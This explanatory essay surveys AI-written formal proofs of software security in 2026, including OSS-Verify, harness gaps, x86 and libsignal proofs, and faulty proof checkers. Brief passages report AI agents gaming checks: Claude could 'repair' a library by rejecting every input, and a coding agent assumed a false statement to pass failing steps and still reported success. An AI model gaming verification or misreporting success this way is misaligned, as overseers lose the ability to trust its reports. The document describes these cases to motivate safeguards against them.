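Most of this disagreement comes from people having different software in mind. The optimists have the better case for browsers and phones, which have well-funded makers and automatic updates. When a router's maker no longer patches it, making vulnerabilities easier to find helps only the attacker. Company servers are in between, and whether they become safer probably depends more on how fast their owners install patches than on whether attackers or defenders have the better AI model.

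The optimists' forecast should soon be testable. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products should start to fall. Mosk saw no fall by September 2026 but did not expect one yet, because attackers had largely prepared those exploits before the launch. The 13 firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would take a while to show. N-days need a separate count. Only five of the flaws that these firms published in the months after the launch had their first known attack within the 90 days after publication. If tools like the one Google found spread, that number should rise first.

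## Late 2026: proofs written by AI

A software maker that searches its code with AI and finds nothing more still doesn't know whether any flaws are left. A proof can settle that for the properties it covers, but the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20.5 person-years, and few projects can spare that much labor. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Language models often invent things, but a proof checker rejects an invented proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code that comes with a proof than code that people wrote by hand.

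That was in December 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A proof needs a specification, and most libraries don't have one. The project, OSS-Verify, instead uses the fuzz harnesses developers have already written for Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Developers expect that no input will make a harness crash, and this is a modest specification. A fuzzer checks it only for the inputs it tries. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs of just five bytes, and a fuzzer that ran 5,000 a second would need seven years to try them all.

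A proof can cover every input because it treats the input as an unknown, much as algebra shows that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *a*² − *b*² for all numbers without trying any. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Verify produces such a proof.

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It includes the memory checks that fuzzing uses, so a bad access makes the program crash.
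2. The system combines the program's machine code with formal models of the processor and of the way Linux runs programs. From these it automatically generates a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude writes a proof of the theorem in the language of the proof checker Rocq.
4. Rocq's small core checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.
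5. If the library has a flaw that makes the theorem false, Claude repairs the library. The system then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

Claude could cheat in the last step by making the library refuse every input, which would "repair" any flaw because the library would never crash. OSS-Verify therefore penalises repairs, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logs every repair for auditing.

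### What the proofs cover

Claude proved the theorem for 239 harnesses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The seL4 team wrote roughly 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, people would have needed 18,000 person-years. The comparison is unfair to people, though, because a proof about machine code takes many more small steps than one about C.

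Generating so much text is still expensive. Lim and colleagues list the cost of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, among the things that have to improve before proving a library becomes as routine as fuzzing it. Reusing proofs for code that several libraries share would also reduce the cost.

The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs, roughly one per harness, in libraries that Google's fuzzers had already tested. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. A fuzzer can miss such cases for years, but a proof has to cover them all.

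A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it works correctly, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash. Some harnesses check more, for example by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original, and the proof then covers that check too. Anthropic went further with the Linux kernel code that handles the zlib compression format, using Claude to prove that the code follows the format's published standard.

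The news headline *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) suggests that Claude verified the libraries themselves. EconoTimes' headline, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is more accurate because each proof covers only one harness and one kind of failure.

The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, with every library built into the program, while most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors. Many flaws in C code are the same on every processor, so a proof for one is good evidence about the others. But the fault in Cryspen's libcrux appeared only on processors that lacked a particular instruction, so a proof for a processor with that instruction would not have revealed it. The 64 MB limit is easier to fix, because anyone can raise it and have the model prove the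 theorem again.

The trusted computing base consists of the theorem and its harness, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq together with the computer it runs on.

### The client that reads twice

In November Lim and colleagues, a group at the National University of Singapore that has worked on fuzzing for a decade, published an example of a library that passes OSS-Verify's test and still has a vulnerability. The library lets a program read data in pieces. One function opens the data and sets a position to zero. A second copies the next piece and moves the position forward, and a third closes the data. The second must never read past the end, so it limits how much it copies. In simplified form:

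```
if (wanted > size)
    wanted = size;                 // should be size - position
copy(buffer, data + position, wanted);
position = position + wanted;
```

The mistake is in the second line, which limits each read to the total size of the data, even if the program has already read some of it. The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Nothing has been read before that first read, so the limit is correct and the theorem is true for every input. But another program could read 64 bytes of data 40 bytes at a time.

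| Read | Position before | Bytes requested | Bytes left | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's only read | 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| The other program's first read | 0 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| The other program's second read | 40 | 40 | 24 | 40, including 16 past the end |

The other program behaved correctly, since programs normally read in pieces like this. The 16 extra bytes could come from whatever is next in memory, such as somebody's password. The proof is correct, but it covers only programs that read once.

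### Harnesses for every legal use

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with "verification harnesses", which use the input to decide which calls to make. In their example, the first byte of each pair selects an operation, such as 0 for opening and 1 for reading, and the second gives a size. An input made of 0, 64, then 64 bytes of data, then 1, 40, 1, 40 opens the data and reads 40 bytes twice. A proof for all inputs now has to cover that sequence, and Claude could not prove the theorem without repairing the flaw.

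The harness must also avoid misusing the library. If it reads from data that it has already closed, the program may crash, but the library is not at fault. To find the rules for correct use, one AI agent studies the library's code and documentation. A second agent writes the harness, and a third writes the rules about the order of operations in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read after a close until the next open". A final step checks that the harness and the rules agree. People then review the harness, and Lim and colleagues report that they never had to rewrite one.

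They built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 OSS-Verify libraries with published proofs and counted how many of each library's functions the old and new harnesses call.

| Library | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Varnish | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The old proofs are stronger than these percentages suggest. A harness that calls one function may run much of the library's code, and developers usually fuzz the functions that receive untrusted data, which attackers can reach most easily. But a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order. The new bugs that Lim and colleagues found by running ordinary fuzzing with their harnesses are better evidence that the gap matters.

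The new harnesses still don't cover every legal use. In the published example, a single byte gives the length of the data, so the data can never be longer than 255 bytes, and the proof would not rule out a flaw that needs 300. The example harness also never keeps two sets of data open at once, although the paper counts that as a legal use. Such gaps are easy to miss even in 50 lines of code. The encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS are among those whose users would benefit most from a proof, but Lim and colleagues left them out because each has more than 2,000 functions and people could not properly review a harness that large.

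The new theorems are also much harder to prove. With a fuzz harness, Claude can follow one fixed sequence of calls from start to finish. With three possible operations at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 calls, and the harness allows far longer ones. The proof therefore needs an invariant, as seL4's did. Here the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size.

1. Opening the data sets the position to zero, so the invariant is true.
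2. If a correct read starts at position 40 of 64, it copies at most 24 bytes, so the position ends at 64 or less and the invariant is still true.
3. The faulty read can move the position from 40 to 80, which breaks the invariant, so the proof fails at exactly the line with the mistake.

In a real library, the invariants describe large structures in memory and specify which part of the program may free each buffer. The model has to find these invariants and prove that they hold for the machine code, where the compiler has obscured much of the source code's structure. Lim and colleagues have not proved their own theorems. They published the harnesses as a challenge to others.

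### The processor on most desks

OSS-Verify's proofs are for RISC-V partly because RISC-V processors are simple to describe. In mid-September, Zellic, the security company that examined Ubuntu's Rust commands, began working with V12 on proofs for the far more complicated x86 processors in most laptops and servers. By the end of October they had what Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes is the first published proof about everything an ordinary x86 Linux program does, from when the system loads it until it exits. Zellic's specialists guided AI models, and Lean checked the result.

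Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most versions of Linux. Even a very simple program runs a lot of glibc's code before its own first line. That code compares text with a function that programmers wrote directly in machine instructions for speed. On the processor the team chose, the function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The RISC-V equivalent in a simpler C library has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

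The theorem covers every run of one program, provided that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, the operating system grants every memory request, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but limits what the program may print before crashing. The proof took about six weeks and shows that such proofs are possible on x86. Proving a whole library on x86 would be a much larger job.

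### Signal, down to the machine code

On 10 November Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. The proof covers something users care about more than crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used, in which a person guides one AI agent in writing the specification while other agents search for proofs by themselves. The proofs cover the machine code for Arm processors, which most phones use.

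One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means the conversation becomes secret again after an attacker who copied the keys loses access. The proofs also cover authentication, so that an attacker can't pose as someone else, and the secrecy of the exchange in which two phones first agree on a key. Cryptographers had already proved such properties for message protocols, and others had proved parts of cryptographic code correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe theirs as the first proofs to connect the two for the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

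The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties. A mistake in those lines could make the theorem weaker than it looks. Together they are more than five times as long as the abstract specification of seL4.

The guarantee also depends on the mathematical problems underlying Signal's encryption being hard to solve. It covers only the library, so spyware that takes over the phone can still read messages on the screen.

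### Faulty checkers

Rocq and Lean, like Isabelle, have a small core that checks every proof, but many other verification tools don't. Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, translates the program and its specification into logical questions for a solver, z3, which searches for a case in which the program breaks its specification. Verus accepts the program if z3 reports that no such case exists. Anyone can check a case that the solver finds, but a report that none exists comes with no proof to check.

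Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, solves this by requiring the solver to give reasons. Suppose the question is whether two statements, *x* and *y*, can be true or false in a way that meets four conditions:

- *x* or *y* is true.
- *x* is true or *y* is false.
- *x* is false or *y* is true.
- *x* or *y* is false.

The solver could answer "no" and give two reasons. If *x* were false, the first condition would make *y* true, which breaks the second, so *x* must be true. If *x* is true, the third condition makes *y* true, which breaks the fourth. A program that checks such reasons only has to follow them, so it is much simpler than the solver and easier to prove correct. Philipp had AI agents write two separate checkers for most kinds of answer, with proofs that both are correct, and used them to confirm all 3,726 answers that z3 gave for 20 Rust packages.

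The work also exposed faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3. Some of the solvers could report that no solution existed when one did. An engineer using such a solver to check whether an attack on a system is possible could wrongly conclude that it isn't.

Philipp also assumes that the agents will cheat. A programmer can tell Verus to accept a statement without proof, and anything follows from a false statement, so a model can "prove" any program by assuming something false. Philipp cites a coding agent that used an assumption to get past its failing steps and still reported success. His system lists every unproved assumption and stops agents from editing a specification after a person has reviewed it. When he planted defects to test these safeguards, the proved checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules on the agents had six gaps that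 let some through, which he then fixed.

One test revealed that the checker's specification didn't require the message on the screen to match the checker's decision to accept or reject a proof. A version that decided correctly but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected passed verification. Philipp added the requirement, and acknowledges that protecting a specification from changes doesn't make it right.

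Faults in a checker are especially dangerous inside an operating system. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel after an automatic check that they are safe. The check rejects some harmless programs because it looks at each number separately. Suppose a program has an 800-byte buffer, fills part of it, and then writes only as much as still fits. The kernel calculates that the second write can start anywhere from 0 to 800 and be up to 800 bytes long. It rejects the program because the write might then end at 1,600. But a later start always means a shorter write, so the total never exceeds 800.

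Researchers had built a system that lets users submit a proof that their program is safe, which a checker in the kernel examines. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in that checker's roughly 5,000 lines of C. For some proof steps it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, so an attacker could forge a proof and load an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, is 1.3 times as fast and comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a proof only if the kernel's safety condition holds, never misuses memory, and finishes in time proportional to its input size. People still have to trust the part of the kernel that writes the safety condition, the tool that produces Keel's C code and the compiler.

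The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code outside Lean's core that Lean programs use when they run. As in the systems that Fonseca and Kobeissi examined, the flaw was in code that nobody had proved correct.

### Buterin's small core

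Vitalik Buterin's plan is to prove a small core and run everything else in sandboxes. Every proof leaves something out, and the plan lets people choose deliberately what that is. It is close to Anderson's security kernel of 1972, but the reason for keeping the core small has changed. AI models can now write very long proofs, so the length of the code matters less, and the limit is how much people can specify and review.

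The plan suits a cryptocurrency wallet well. The secret key that authorises payments can stay in the core, which signs them, so a flaw in the part that draws charts or fetches prices can't reveal the key. But the core also has to show the owner the amount and recipient of each payment. If a sandboxed program did that, an attacker who took it over could show one recipient and ask the core to sign a payment to another, and the core would follow its specification and sign.

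This approach suits a messaging app less well, because the part that displays messages has to see them, so it must either join the core or be able to leak everything it shows. Designers of secure kernels had the same problem with printing programs. The sandbox and the operating system beneath it also need proofs, or an attacker could reach the core through them.

For new systems, Buterin's plan is probably the best use of proofs, because it puts the effort where a flaw would do the most harm and limits what people have to specify. It helps less with existing programs, whose parts often share memory and permissions. Developers would first have to separate those parts, as DARPA's engineers did with the helicopter's software.

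### Who checks the specification?

In September the head of Anthropic's Claude Code announced that a model had turned code for building AI agents into formal descriptions, leading to 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real and praise the method for finding them, but argue that this doesn't show the code is correct. A model that writes both a formal description of a program and the statement to prove about it can get either one wrong. If it does, a checked proof is about the wrong program or the wrong property. They conclude that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with deciding what to prove, but Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a worked example.

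OSS-Verify partly avoids this problem because it works on the actual machine code and generates its theorem automatically. A model can't misread the program or weaken the theorem unnoticed. However, the theorem can require only what the harness already checks. AlphaProof Code proves far more, but people have to approve a much longer specification.

People can test a specification before they rely on it. Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM turned a zero into a one, an error that anyone would have noticed by running it on a few known values. Philipp has separate AI agents look for cases that a specification wrongly allows, and turns each one into a test that the program must reject. Such tests make mistakes rarer, but they can't show that none is left. Keeping the specification short helps more, but a specification of everything a web browser should do could be as hard to review as the browser's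 code.

Some requirements are hard to write down because nobody has thought of them, as happened with speculative execution. A proof protects against attacks on the stated property, however clever, but not against attacks on a property nobody stated.

Other requirements depend on what people intend. A program can check that a payment carries the owner's signature but not whether a fraudster talked the owner into signing.

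Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but not reassured when someone says they have "formally verified" a system, because people use the phrase for very different things. For example, it applies both to OSS-Verify's theorem about one harness, which rules out crashes in one pattern of use, and to AlphaProof Code's theorems about Signal, which cover the secrecy of people's messages. The label is useful only when it comes with the theorem and its assumptions.

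### Proofs for code that keeps changing

AI considerably weakens the old objection that every change to a program would invalidate its proof. When the code changes but the requirement doesn't, the system can generate a new theorem and a model can try to prove it, as Claude did after each repair in OSS-Verify. Nobody has to read the new proof. Lim and colleagues expect developers to maintain and review a verification harness along with the code, as a lasting description of how others may use the library.

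A proof about machine code is easier to invalidate than one about source code, because upgrading the compiler can change most of a program's instructions even if nobody has edited the source. The work needed for each release depends partly on whether the model can adapt the old proof, which specialists call "proof repair", or has to start again. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026), published in November, includes a section on proof repair in its advice to designers of new languages.

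Proofs can also delay urgent fixes. Suppose a library needs a security patch today and a new proof takes three days. Waiting gives attackers three more days to use the flaw, but releasing at once means people run a patch that may be faulty until the proof is finished. Most developers would release at once, and they can still find a fault while working on the proof, before attackers do.

When a change alters what the program is supposed to do, people also have to change the specification, and AI reduces that work much less. A new way to read data in the example library would need new rules about when a program may use it. Under pressure to release, developers may leave the harness unchanged, and the proof would cover a shrinking part of what the library does.

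People also have to use the proved version of the software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this among the reasons that verification is rare, along with its cost and the lack of tools for older languages such as COBOL, some of which have no precise mathematical definition to base a proof on. OSS-Verify has the same problem. Where Claude had to repair a library before it could finish the proof, the proof applies to the repaired version. If the maintainers reject the repair, or users don't install it, those users are still running a version that Claude found to be faulty.
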